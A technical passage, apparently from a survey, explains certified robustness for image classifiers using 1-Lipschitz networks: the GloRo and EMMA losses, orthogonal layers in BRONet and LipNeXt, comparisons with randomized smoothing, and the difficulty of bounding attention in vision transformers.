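### A class for uncertified images

LiResNet does not force its constant to be 1. The loss penalizes a high constant, using a method called GloRo (for "globally robust"). Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, added an artificial class, written ⊥, that stands for "not certified". If the network predicts class j, the score of ⊥ is the largest value, over all other classes i, of

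fᵢ + ε·Kⱼᵢ,

where fᵢ is the score of class i and Kⱼᵢ bounds how fast the gap between the two scores can change. If class j still beats ⊥, no change within radius ε can alter the prediction. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy with one more class, which is never the right answer.

The bound Kⱼᵢ is the Lipschitz constant of all the layers before the last, multiplied by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. This length is √2 for perpendicular unit vectors, which gives the formula from the first section. It falls to 1 when the unit vectors are 60 degrees apart, so two classes this similar need a margin about 30% smaller.

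Only the slope near an image matters for its certificate, but Leino and colleagues proved that a single constant for the whole input space can be enough. If local slopes can certify some finite set of points, another classifier exists whose global constant certifies the same points. Its score is based on the distance to the decision boundary, which has the same slope everywhere. Training may not find that classifier. On TinyImageNet, their network had a global bound of 12.5, and the steepest slope they could find was 5.9. The slopes they found around individual images averaged only 0.8, so the global bound still certified much smaller radii than local bounds could have.

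In return, training is much faster than with BCP, an earlier method that computes a bound for each image. On CIFAR-10, an epoch took 6.9 seconds, compared with 47.5 for BCP and 1.8 for ordinary training.

### Why many classes need a different loss

Only the strongest rival class determines the score of ⊥. With many classes, lowering that rival's score may let another class take its place. Hu, Zou and colleagues counted how often an image's strongest rival changed from one epoch to the next. Over the first 100 epochs, it changed for more than 30% of images on TinyImageNet, but only about 10% on CIFAR-10.

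The Efficient Margin Maximization (EMMA) loss adds ε̃ᵢ·K to the score of every wrong class i at once, where K bounds the slope of the gap between that score and the correct class's score. The radius ε̃ᵢ is the radius the network can already certify against class i, limited to between zero and the target ε.

Suppose the correct class scores 2.0, K is 1 for every pair, and the target radius is 0.14. A rival at 2.3 is ahead, so EMMA adds nothing, and training focuses on classifying the input correctly. A rival at 1.95 trails by 0.05, so EMMA adds 0.05 and creates a tie, which the network can break by widening the gap or reducing K. A rival at 1.0 trails by more than the target radius requires, so EMMA adds only 0.14, raising it to 1.14.

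Tsuzuku and colleagues' loss also raises the score of every wrong class, but always by the full amount. Hu, Zou and colleagues found that this restricts the network too strongly early in training, so it needed weaker data augmentation or a smaller training radius and produced worse results.

Compared with the best earlier GloRo loss, EMMA raised LiResNet's certified accuracy by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and by more than a point on TinyImageNet. Clean accuracy on TinyImageNet fell by about two points.

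### The first ImageNet result

The ImageNet network has 86 million parameters. Hu, Zou and colleagues trained it for 400 epochs on eight A100 GPUs, and it reached 45.6% clean and 35.0% certified accuracy at 36/255. Certifying all 50,000 validation images took less than a minute.

Having many classes remained a problem even with EMMA. In a separate experiment at radius 1, Hu, Zou and colleagues trained networks on subsets of 100 to 1,000 ImageNet classes. Going from 100 classes to all 1,000 reduced an ordinary network's accuracy by about 10%, but reduced the certified network's clean and certified accuracy by about 30%. They suggest that the network has to keep a gap between every pair of neighbouring classes, and that with more classes it becomes harder to place all these gaps where no images lie.

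### Adding capacity with dense layers

In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) observed that LiResNet stops improving after about a dozen blocks, when it still cannot overfit even the CIFAR-10 training images. They tried several kinds of layer in search of a more efficient way to add capacity.

The most effective option was to add, after the neck, a stack of eight dense layers with 2,048 units each. A dense layer of this size has 4.2 million weights and uses each one once per image. A 3×3 convolution over 512 channels has 2.4 million weights but applies them at 256 positions, so it needs 144 times as many multiplications. Large dense layers tend to overfit in ordinary training, but the limit on the Lipschitz constant largely prevents this.

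They also made the dense layers exactly orthogonal. Given a square matrix V of free parameters, the Cholesky decomposition finds a lower triangular matrix L with LLᵀ = VVᵀ, and L⁻¹V is then orthogonal. This gives the same result as applying the Gram–Schmidt process to the rows of V. For rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the process scales the first to (0.71, 0.71). It then subtracts from the second row its component along the first, leaving (−0.5, 0.5), and scales that to (−0.71, 0.71). The layer adds the identity matrix to its free parameters, as LiResNet does, and then makes the sum orthogonal.

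The next table shows how certified accuracy at 36/255 changed as they added these parts. All the networks trained partly on generated images.

| Change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 12 blocks, 512 channels | 70.0% | 41.5% |
| Eight dense layers added | 73.4% | 43.6% |
| Orthogonal layers in the neck | 74.5% | 44.9% |
| Dense layers made orthogonal, with identity added | 75.6% | 46.5% |

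Layers that mix information between distant positions, as a substitute for the attention used in transformers, changed the results by at most 0.3 points.

Hu, Leino and colleagues reported ImageNet results only for a network trained with generated images, which reached 38.3% certified accuracy. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, retrained the architecture on the real images alone. With 98 million parameters, it reached 47.3% clean and 35.3% certified accuracy, the latter only 0.3 points above LiResNet's. The dense layers therefore seem to help much less on ImageNet, at least without extra data.

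### Block reflectors and logit annealing

Lai and colleagues' own network, BRONet, makes convolutions orthogonal too. Its building block is the block reflector,

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V has more rows than columns. The matrix reverses the part of a vector that lies in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves the rest alone, so it cannot change the vector's length. With the single column (1, 1), it turns (3, 1) into (−1, −3). A square V would reverse everything and leave nothing to learn, so BRONet's ImageNet convolutions use half as many columns as rows.

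For a convolution, the layer applies this formula separately at each frequency of the Fourier transform. Unlike SOC and LOT, two earlier orthogonal convolutions, it needs no iterative approximation, which could make the layer deviate slightly from 1-Lipschitz. A single reflector can represent only some orthogonal matrices, so BRONet stacks several.

The other addition is the logit annealing loss. It subtracts an offset of 2 from the correct class's score, divides all scores by a temperature T = 0.75, and computes the probability p of the correct class. The loss is

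−T(1 − p)⁵ log p.

The factor (1 − p)⁵ gives images with large margins very little weight in the loss. With two classes, raising an image's margin from 0 to 1 lowers the loss by 1.10, but raising it from 2 to 3 lowers it by only 0.02. Without the factor, the second increase would lower the loss by 0.34. In a 1-Lipschitz network, certifying a radius of 36/255 takes a margin of only 0.2, so raising margins above 2 would not improve results on the usual benchmarks.

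Lai and colleagues measured each change on ImageNet without generated data.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Recipe* architecture, retrained | 47.3% | 35.3% | 16.9% |
| With logit annealing | 47.8% | 36.6% | 18.7% |
| With ℓ2 pooling as well | 48.8% | 37.1% | 18.8% |
| With block reflectors as well (BRONet) | 49.3% | 37.6% | 19.6% |

The loss accounts for more than half of the 2.3-point gain at 36/255, and the new orthogonal layers account for half a point. BRONet has 86 million parameters, as many as the original LiResNet.

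### Penalize the constant or fix it by construction

For each layer, the designer must either penalize the Lipschitz constant, as GloRo does, or compute the weights with a formula that keeps the constant at or below 1. The penalty works with ordinary convolutions and needs little extra memory. The formula guarantees the bound from the first training step, but requires computing valid weights from the free parameters at every step.

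*1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) gives formulas for how the computation and memory of seven 1-Lipschitz layers grow with image size, channels and batch size. The table applies these formulas, and Lai and colleagues' formula for the block reflector, to one 3×3 convolution with 512 channels, a 16×16 feature map and a batch of 256 images. Computation is for the forward pass, relative to an ordinary convolution, and memory assumes four bytes per number.

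| Layer | How it limits the constant | Computation | Training memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | no limit | 1 | 0.14 GB |
| AOL | rescales the weights | 1.1 | 0.18 GB |
| CPL | residual form, power iteration | 2.0 | 0.41 GB |
| SLL | residual form, rescaled weights | 2.1 | 0.45 GB |
| SOC | exponential series, five terms | 5.0 | 0.68 GB |
| Cayley | matrix inverse at each frequency | 0.3 | 0.74 GB |
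| Block reflector | smaller inverse at each frequency | 0.2 | 0.87 GB |
| LOT | ten Newton steps at each frequency | 9.0 | 11.1 GB |

The formulas keep only the leading terms, so they are a rough guide to running time. Cayley and block reflector layers seem to need little computation here partly because their weights are prepared once for a whole large batch. That work grows with the cube of the number of channels and with the area of the feature map, and Prach and colleagues expect large Cayley and LOT networks to take a long time to train. After training, the weights can be prepared once and stored, except in SOC, which applies several convolutions to every new image.

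When Lai and colleagues swapped different layers into the same architecture, memory limited the network's depth. They could fit twelve convolutional layers with SOC, SLL, block reflectors or a penalty, but only six with Cayley and two with LOT. On CIFAR-10 with generated images, block reflectors (78.3%) and SOC (78.2%) barely improved on the 78.1% certified accuracy of penalized convolutions at a radius of 36/255.

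The choice of method matters more for dense layers. In Hu, Leino and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 78.1% with Cholesky layers and 77.0% with penalized dense layers. They explain that power iteration converges more slowly on the long vectors of a dense layer, so the penalty gives a less reliable training signal. Matrix exponentials, the dense version of SOC, also reached 78.1%, but an epoch took 51.2 seconds instead of 32.4. Cayley layers took 37.8 seconds per epoch and reached 77.2%.

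A sensible default is therefore to penalize the convolutions and make the dense layers orthogonal with Cholesky decomposition. BRONet also combines penalized and orthogonal layers on ImageNet, with a penalized stem and six more penalized convolutions before its eight block reflector layers.

### Why the gains levelled off

Without generated data, making these networks larger soon brought only small gains in certified accuracy. Tripling LiResNet's depth from 12 to 36 blocks raised certified accuracy from 66.3% to 66.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 30.3% to 30.4% on TinyImageNet. Widening it from 64 to 512 channels, which multiplies the weights in the blocks by 64, added 2.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 on TinyImageNet. Even with generated data, using sixteen dense layers instead of eight added less than half a point on either CIFAR dataset.

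Hu, Leino and colleagues suspect that small errors in each layer's bound compound with depth. If each bound were 2% too high, their product would be 27% too high after 12 layers and 104% too high after 36. Training would then have to make a deep network flatter than certification requires. Orthogonal layers should reduce this problem, but block reflectors added only half a point on ImageNet, so loose bounds are probably not the main cause.

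Lai and colleagues offer a theoretical reason, which is that a low Lipschitz constant limits how many images can have large margins at once. Their theorem is not very informative at realistic sizes, because it gives a useful limit only if a measure of the network's flexibility is below one half. Their upper bound on that measure is the average length of the images times L, divided by the target margin. This bound is about 140 for CIFAR-10 images with colour values around 0.5, L = 1 and a margin of 0.2. Their experiments are better evidence, since no training image reached a margin above 2, even when they increased the reward for large margins.

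Researchers often find that 1-Lipschitz networks have difficulty fitting the training images. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) reports that fitting the training data generally seems harder for these networks than generalizing from it. More flexible layers do not necessarily help. The thesis *Robust image classification with 1-Lipschitz networks* proves that the usual activation function has a theoretical shortcoming and offers a replacement without it, but the replacement barely improved robust classifiers, and the amount of training data mattered much more.

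TinyImageNet, with 500 images per class, fits that conclusion. Hu, Zou and colleagues found that their models overfit it easily, so they added stronger augmentation. Lai and colleagues retrained the *Recipe* architecture with 133 million parameters and reached 26.2% certified accuracy, compared with 30.6% for the original LiResNet, which has 49 million. BRONet reached 29.0%, also lower than the original. Lai and colleagues trained for a larger radius, which may explain part of the difference.

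On ImageNet, no one had tested these designs far beyond 100 million parameters. The evidence for a plateau comes mostly from much smaller datasets.

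## Training 1-Lipschitz networks with a billion parameters

LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, has up to two billion parameters, more than twenty times as many as BRONet. Without generated training data, it certifies 41.2% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, 3.6 percentage points more than BRONet. Training at this size is feasible because the optimizer itself keeps the weight matrices orthogonal and shifts of the feature map replace convolutions.

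### Updating an orthogonal matrix

Earlier orthogonal layers compute their matrices from free parameters at every training step, and gradients must pass back through that computation. LipNeXt stores the orthogonal matrix itself, and the optimizer uses only updates that keep it orthogonal. Mathematicians have long used this technique, called manifold optimization, but Hu and colleagues know of no earlier use of it for certification.

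Let X be an orthogonal matrix and G the gradient of the loss with respect to it. Ordinary training would subtract a multiple of G from X, which generally destroys orthogonality. The optimizer first removes the part of G that would change lengths:

grad = G − X(XᵀG + GᵀX)/2.

Suppose X is the 2×2 identity matrix and G has rows (1, 3) and (1, 2). The subtracted part has rows (1, 2) and (2, 2), which leaves a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). This matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that reflecting it across the diagonal reverses every sign, so it describes a direction of rotation.

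A straight step in that direction still stretches vectors a little. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new matrix would have rows (1, −0.1) and (0.1, 1), which lengthens every vector by 0.5%. A thousand such steps would lengthen it about 145 times. The optimizer therefore multiplies X by exp(A), where A is the skew-symmetric update −η·Xᵀgrad, η is the learning rate (up to a constant factor), and

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

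The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is always orthogonal. In the example it is a rotation by 0.1 radians, with rows (0.995, −0.100) and (0.100, 0.995).

LipNeXt combines this update with Adam, a standard optimizer that rescales each entry using running averages of past gradients. The paper's pseudocode omits the conversion to skew-symmetric form, so anyone reimplementing the method should start from the update equation.

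Computing the exponential exactly at every step would take too long for matrices with thousands of rows. But large networks train with small learning rates, around 0.001, so A is usually small and the first few terms of the series are enough. Hu and colleagues choose the number of terms from the Frobenius norm of A, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The last column below, derived from the series, gives the most that one update can change a vector's length.

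| Frobenius norm of A | Terms kept | Largest change in length |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | up to A² | 0.00002% |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | up to A³ | 0.004% |
| 0.25 to 1 | up to A⁴ | 0.08% |
| 1 or more | exact exponential | none |

Each update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications. SOC, the earlier orthogonal convolution, typically needs more terms of the same series because it applies the series to the full parameters instead of a small update.

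The remaining errors accumulate over training steps and multiply across layers. Even in the smallest range, 1,250 steps (one ImageNet epoch with 1,024 images per batch) could stretch vectors by 0.024% in one layer. At the end of each epoch, the optimizer therefore computes the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ and replaces X with UVᵀ. This sets every singular value to 1 and gives the orthogonal matrix nearest to X.

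LipNeXt also adapts Lookahead, a method that stabilizes training by periodically averaging the current weights with those from K steps earlier. The average of two orthogonal matrices is usually not orthogonal. For example, averaging rotations by 0° and 90° gives a matrix that shrinks every vector by 29%. The optimizer instead sums the K skew-symmetric updates and applies half of the sum to the earlier matrix, which in this example gives a rotation by 45°. In higher dimensions, the result is only approximately halfway between the two matrices because the order of rotations matters, but the approximation is good when the updates are small.

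### Mixing positions with shifts

These matrices combine the channels at one position of the feature map, so the network needs another way to combine positions. Brau and colleagues know of no manifold update that works directly on a convolution kernel and keeps the convolution 1-Lipschitz. Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by combining positions with an operation that has no weights.

Suppose a row has four positions and three channels:

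| Channel | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| a, shifted right | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 1, 2, 3 |
| b, shifted left | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6, 7, 8, 5 |
| c, left in place | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 9, 10, 11, 12 |

The second position held 2, 6 and 10 before the shift. It now holds 1, 7 and 10, so the next matrix can combine information from three neighbouring positions. The shift only reorders the numbers, so it doesn't change the length of the whole vector. On an image, four groups of channels move up, down, left and right, and the rest stay in place. With 4,096 channels and the setting from the paper's ablations, each moving group has 256 channels and 3,072 channels stay.

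Hu and colleagues justify the choice with a theorem about depthwise convolutions, which apply a separate small kernel to each channel. With wrap-around edges, such a convolution preserves all distances only if each kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift each channel and possibly flip its sign.

The reason is easiest to see along a row, where a single bright pixel produces a copy of the kernel. A length-preserving map must send two different pixels to perpendicular outputs. If the kernel had two or more non-zero entries, we could place two copies so that only the last non-zero entry of one overlaps the first of the other. The product of those two entries is not zero, so the outputs would not be perpendicular.

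This argument holds only if the row is long enough that the copies do not also overlap by wrapping around the edge. The published theorem omits that condition, and its proof has a gap. On a wrap-around row of three pixels, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) preserves the length of every input. This exception does not matter in practice for small kernels on a 16×16 feature map.

The theorem also does not cover convolutions that mix channels. These can be orthogonal without being shifts, as in BRONet. LipNeXt builds a restricted convolution of this kind by applying an orthogonal matrix R before the shift and its transpose Rᵀ after it. Without R, the same channels would move in every block.

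### The complete block

One LipNeXt block computes

Z = σ(M·Rᵀ·S(R(X + p)) + b),

where S is the shift, M is a second orthogonal matrix, b is a bias and σ is the activation.

The block adds a positional encoding p, one learned number per position, to every channel. Wrap-around shifts treat all positions alike, so without p the blocks could not distinguish the centre of an image from its edge. Filling the edges with zeros also encodes some information about position, but it discards values. In the example above, channel a would become 0, 1, 2, 3, and its length would fall from 5.5 to 3.7. Adding p does not change the distance between two inputs, because both receive the same numbers.

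The activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. With β = 0.5, it can reproduce MinMax, the sorting activation in LiResNet, when placed between a rotation and its inverse. For the pair (1, 3), the rotation gives (−2, 4)/√2, taking the absolute value of the first entry gives (2, 4)/√2, and rotating back gives (3, 1), the sorted pair. LipNeXt uses β = 0.75 by default.

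The rest of the network follows LiResNet, except that ℓ2 pooling replaces the neck, because the optimizer handles only square matrices. Training uses the EMMA loss.

Nearly all the parameters are in R and M. With C channels, each matrix has C² entries, so the total is about 2 × depth × C². For 32 blocks with 4,096 channels, this is 2 × 32 × 4,096² = 1.07 billion. With 5,792 channels, it is 2.15 billion. An orthogonal matrix has only C(C − 1)/2 degrees of freedom, so the smaller network has about 537 million.

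### TinyImageNet and ImageNet results

The TinyImageNet results help separate the effect of the design from that of size. All the networks below trained without generated data.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLL X-Large | 1.1 billion | 32.1% | 23.2% | 12.0% |
| LiResNet, original | 49 million | 44.6% | 30.6% | – |
| BRONet | 75 million | 41.2% | 29.0% | 12.1% |
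| LipNeXt, 1,024 channels | 64 million | 42.5% | 32.0% | 15.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2,048 channels | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 18.0% |

SLL X-Large, an older design in the table, already had more than a billion parameters but certified fewer images than much smaller networks. The smaller LipNeXt beats BRONet by 3 points at 36/255, but it beats the original LiResNet by only 1.4 points, and its clean accuracy is 2.1 points lower than LiResNet's. Hu and colleagues compare against a weaker version of LiResNet that Lai and colleagues retrained. The larger LipNeXt leads on every measure in the table.

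In the ImageNet results below, the two pairs of columns describe different models, one trained for each radius.

| Network | Parameters | Clean, for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
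| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

(The 51 million for LiResNet is the *LipNeXt* paper's figure. Hu, Zou and colleagues gave 86 million for their ImageNet network.)

When BRONet also trains on generated images, its certified accuracy at 36/255 reaches 40.7%, within half a point of the largest LipNeXt. LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 4.7 points higher.

The improvement is greater at radius 1, but the only other network in that comparison is LiResNet, which did very badly. LipNeXt certifies more images at radius 1 than BRONet does at 108/255, or 0.42, where BRONet's certified accuracy was 19.6%. BRONet might have done better if it had been trained for a larger radius.

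Hu and colleagues do not report a small LipNeXt on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so it is unclear from these results how much of the gain came from size alone. Doubling the parameters from one to two billion added 0.9 points at radius 36/255 and 1.3 points at radius 1. Nobody else seems to have retrained the billion-parameter networks. Brau and colleagues' tutorial explains the method but does not test it.

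### Training speed and low precision

Hu and colleagues measured training time on a machine with eight H100 GPUs. They trained the largest network on two such machines and converted its time to the equivalent for one machine.

| Network | Parameters | Minutes per ImageNet epoch |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 5.3 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 |

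The billion-parameter LipNeXt trains faster than BRONet. Training it for 400 epochs, as LiResNet was, would take about two and a half days on one machine, and training the larger network would take about five days.

LipNeXt's blocks need about 275 billion multiplications per image if they keep LiResNet's 16×16 feature maps. That is nearly 30 times as many as LiResNet's twelve blocks need, but an epoch takes only 1.7 times as long. Most of LipNeXt's computation consists of large matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very efficiently, particularly in low precision.

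LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that covers the same range as ordinary 32-bit numbers but has rounding errors of up to about 0.4%. Orthogonal matrices and shifts keep the values at a similar size from layer to layer, which helps keep training stable. LiResNet, which estimates Lipschitz constants during training, occasionally overflowed in bfloat16, so Hu and colleagues trained it with 32-bit numbers.

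BRONet's Fourier transforms produce complex numbers, which Hu and colleagues report that the usual training software does not support at a comparably low precision. They say BRONet therefore needs about as much memory and computation as it would with 64-bit numbers. LipNeXt's low precision has a possible drawback too. Brau and colleagues point out that whether its Lipschitz constant is valid now depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

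### Which components matter

Hu and colleagues changed one component at a time in the 256-million-parameter network. The table gives certified accuracy at 36/255.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Full LipNeXt | 73.2% | 44.1% |
| No shifts | 53.6% | 32.0% |
| All channels shifted | 67.4% | 39.1% |
| No positional encoding | 72.1% | 43.2% |
| Zeros at the edges instead of wrap-around | 72.6% | 43.7% |
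| MinMax activation | 72.7% | 43.5% |
| Absolute value on all channels | 72.5% | 43.2% |
| No correction after each epoch | 72.3% | 43.3% |
| No Lookahead | 72.4% | 43.5% |

Shifts matter by far the most. Without them, the network processes each position separately until the final pooling. Shifting every channel also hurts, and Hu and colleagues suspect that the network then loses information about where features originally were. Each of the other changes lowers the score by 0.4 to 1.1 points.

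The positional encoding also changes which edge treatment works better. Without the encoding, zeros at the edges beat wrap-around by 0.3 points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but once it is added, wrap-around is better by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on CIFAR-100. This supports the explanation that zeros had helped by marking the edges.

None of these experiments replaced manifold optimization with another way of making matrices orthogonal, such as the Cholesky decomposition, so they do not show that it finds better weights. The main argument for manifold optimization is that each update takes less computation.

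### Randomized smoothing at radius 1

Randomized smoothing still certifies far more ImageNet images than LipNeXt does. The *LipNeXt* paper discusses guarantees and computation but does not compare accuracy. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) reports recent smoothing results at the same radius. Its model, rRCM, is a vision transformer that learns similar representations for clean and noisy versions of an image, then learns to classify noisy images in a single pass.

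| Method | Noisy copies per image | Accuracy at radius 0 | Certified at radius 1 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | none | 41.0% | 22.4% | one pass |
| Smoothing, trained on Gaussian noise | 100,000 | 67.0% | 37.0% | 80 s |
| Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser | 10,000 | 76.2% | 41.4% | 232 s |
| rRCM-B | 10,000 | 76.6% | 45.2% | 6 s |
| rRCM-B-Deep | 100,000 | 77.4% | 51.2% | 101 s |

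The smoothing figures come from 500 test images, so their margin of error is about 4 points, far less than the gap. The evaluation used three noise levels, so a method's accuracies at radius 0 and radius 1 may come from different classifiers. Even at radius 2.5, rRCM-B-Deep certifies 25.0% of the images, a larger share than LipNeXt certifies at radius 1.

A smoothing certificate is valid with 99.9% confidence here, while a Lipschitz certificate has no sampling error. Sampling also limits the radius that smoothing can certify. If all 100,000 noisy copies of an image receive the same label, the lower limit on the winning class's probability is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. At σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.95, so with this many samples smoothing cannot certify any image at radius 1 without more noise.

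When all copies agree, smoothing needs ln α / ln p samples to certify a probability p with error rate α, so lowering the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of samples. This is a slower increase than Hu, Zou and colleagues suggest, since they argue that the number grows exponentially as the permitted error rate falls. However, the error rate never reaches zero, which could matter for security applications.

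Certification takes far less computation with LipNeXt than with randomized smoothing. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images by standard smoothing takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt network would need about two GPU-minutes, judging from its training speed and assuming that a forward pass takes a third as long as a training step. Newer smoothing methods narrow the gap. At six seconds per image, rRCM-B would need about 83 GPU-hours. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with an analytic calculation and reports a nearly tenfold speed-up.

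Brau and colleagues explain that smoothing is itself a Lipschitz method. If p(x) is the probability of a class under the noise, then σΦ⁻¹(p(x)) is a 1-Lipschitz function of the image for any original network. The higher accuracy of smoothing therefore does not mean that Lipschitz bounds are inherently too restrictive. The smoothing results provide strong statistical evidence that 1-Lipschitz class scores can certify about half of ImageNet at radius 1. Researchers have not yet found an architecture and training method that produce such scores in a single pass.

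## Certifying vision transformers

Transformers are the usual architecture for large image models, but deterministic certificates for them are still weak. The best ImageNet result for a transformer that keeps some form of attention is 21.7% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, compared with 41.2% for LipNeXt, which uses shifts instead of attention. Randomized smoothing certifies far more images with a transformer, but needs thousands of passes through the model per image.

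### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. A 224×224 image gives 196 tokens if the patches are 16×16. An attention layer then mixes information between tokens. It multiplies every token by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The score between tokens i and j is the dot product of query i and key j, divided by the square root of their dimension. A softmax turns the scores for token i into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for token i is the weighted average of all the values.

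Unlike a convolution, which applies the same weights to every image, attention computes its weights from the image. Its output therefore depends on products of inputs, and a product gets steeper as its factors grow. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant in any ℓp norm.

Two tokens are enough to show the problem. Suppose each is a single number, 0 and t, and all learned weights are 1. Both scores for the first token are zero, so both weights are 1/2 and the output is t/2. If the first token changes slightly, this output changes at a rate of

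1/2 + t²/4.

The 1/2 is the direct effect of the token's own value. The other term, the variance of the two tokens, comes from the change in the weights. The slope is 25.5 at t = 10 and 2,500.5 at t = 100. At t = 10, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 raises the output from 5 to 7.3.

Pixel values are bounded, so the tokens inside a given network are too, and attention has a Lipschitz constant on bounded inputs. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) collects several bounds on this constant. They grow with the number of tokens and the size of the inputs, so a certificate also needs a limit on token size at every layer.

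Layer normalization, which transformers use throughout, causes a separate problem. It subtracts a token's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The token (0.001, −0.001) becomes (1, −1), and its mirror image becomes (−1, 1), so the layer multiplies the distance between the two tokens by 1,000. Tokens closer to zero give even larger factors. Software usually adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, but with a constant of 10⁻⁶ the slope can still reach 1,000 in each layer.

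### Attention with a finite bound

Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key, and computed both with the same matrix. In the two-token example, the first token now gives nearly all the weight to itself when t = 10, and the slope is about 1. The slope is at most 1.30 for any pair of tokens.

The guaranteed bound is much higher with many tokens. For one head (one set of query, key and value matrices) with N tokens of dimension k and weight matrices of norm 1, the ℓ2 bound is

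√N × (4w + 1) / √k, where w·e^(w+1) = N − 1.

With k = 64, this bound is about 10 for 64 tokens and 24 for 196. At 196 tokens, twelve such layers with skip connections would have a combined bound of about 5×10¹⁶, not counting the other layers. Kim and colleagues found evidence that their bound grows with N at the same rate as the true Lipschitz constant, so a better proof may not help much. They tested the layer on language modelling and did not measure certified accuracy.

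*LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaces every part of the transformer that lacks a Lipschitz constant. Its CenterNorm subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Its attention scales queries, keys and values to about unit length, which limits the attention scores. The leading term of the attention's ℓ2 bound grows with 2N(N − 1), where N is the number of tokens. This factor is 4,704 for a window of 49 tokens and 76,440 for 196.

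LipsFormer also multiplies each residual branch by a small number α. If α is one divided by the number of blocks, the bound for the whole network is e^κ, where κ is the largest constant of any block. The bound is about 2.7 for κ = 1 but about 26 billion for κ = 24. It is guaranteed only at the start of training, because Qi and colleagues do not restrict the weights afterwards.

LipsFormer was designed for stable training, not certification, and its paper reports no certified accuracy. The results still show that replacing the attention formula need not reduce clean accuracy. A LipsFormer with 24 million parameters reached 83.5% on ImageNet, 0.8 points more than the transformer it was based on. In shorter runs, LipsFormer's attention reached 81.6% and distance-based attention 81.3%. The difficulty is keeping the Lipschitz bound small throughout training.

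### Enforcing the bound during training

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) restrict the weights throughout training, but their models are trained on text. After every training step, they limit the singular values of each weight matrix. They also remove layer normalization, divide attention scores by the dimension instead of its square root, and replace x + g(x) with a weighted average of x and g(x). If g never increases distances, neither does the average. The attention layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1 only for tokens of limited size, so they first bound the token size at each layer and then use those bounds to limit the slope.

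A small transformer with a bound below 2 predicted the next character of Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy. The larger model, with 145 million parameters, shows that the bound grows quickly when the weights are less constrained.

| Largest weight norm allowed | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| Unrestricted baseline | none | 39.4% |

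These bounds measure the largest root-mean-square change in any token, so they are not comparable with ℓ2 bounds for images. They are also probably very loose. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the network with the 10²⁶⁴ bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. The experiment therefore does not show that an accurate transformer must be highly sensitive to changes in its input, but a certificate can only use a proven bound. Newhouse and colleagues did not measure certified accuracy.

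### Flattening a pretrained transformer

*CertViT* (Gupta and Verma, 2023) starts with a trained transformer, replaces its attention with the distance-based version and retrains the new attention layers. It then alternates between two steps on each layer. The first moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, such as 0.01, and sets weights smaller than that to zero. The second adjusts the weights to keep the layer's outputs on training images close to the original ones. Each layer can go through this separately, and a final round of training recovers some of the lost accuracy.

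The table gives their results at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. "Before" refers to the network with distance-based attention.

| Dataset and network | Bound before | Bound after | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 8×10¹⁶ | 9.1 | 75.1% | 42.7% | 33.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 layers | 6×10¹⁴ | 12.1 | 46.2% | 21.6% | 9.1% |
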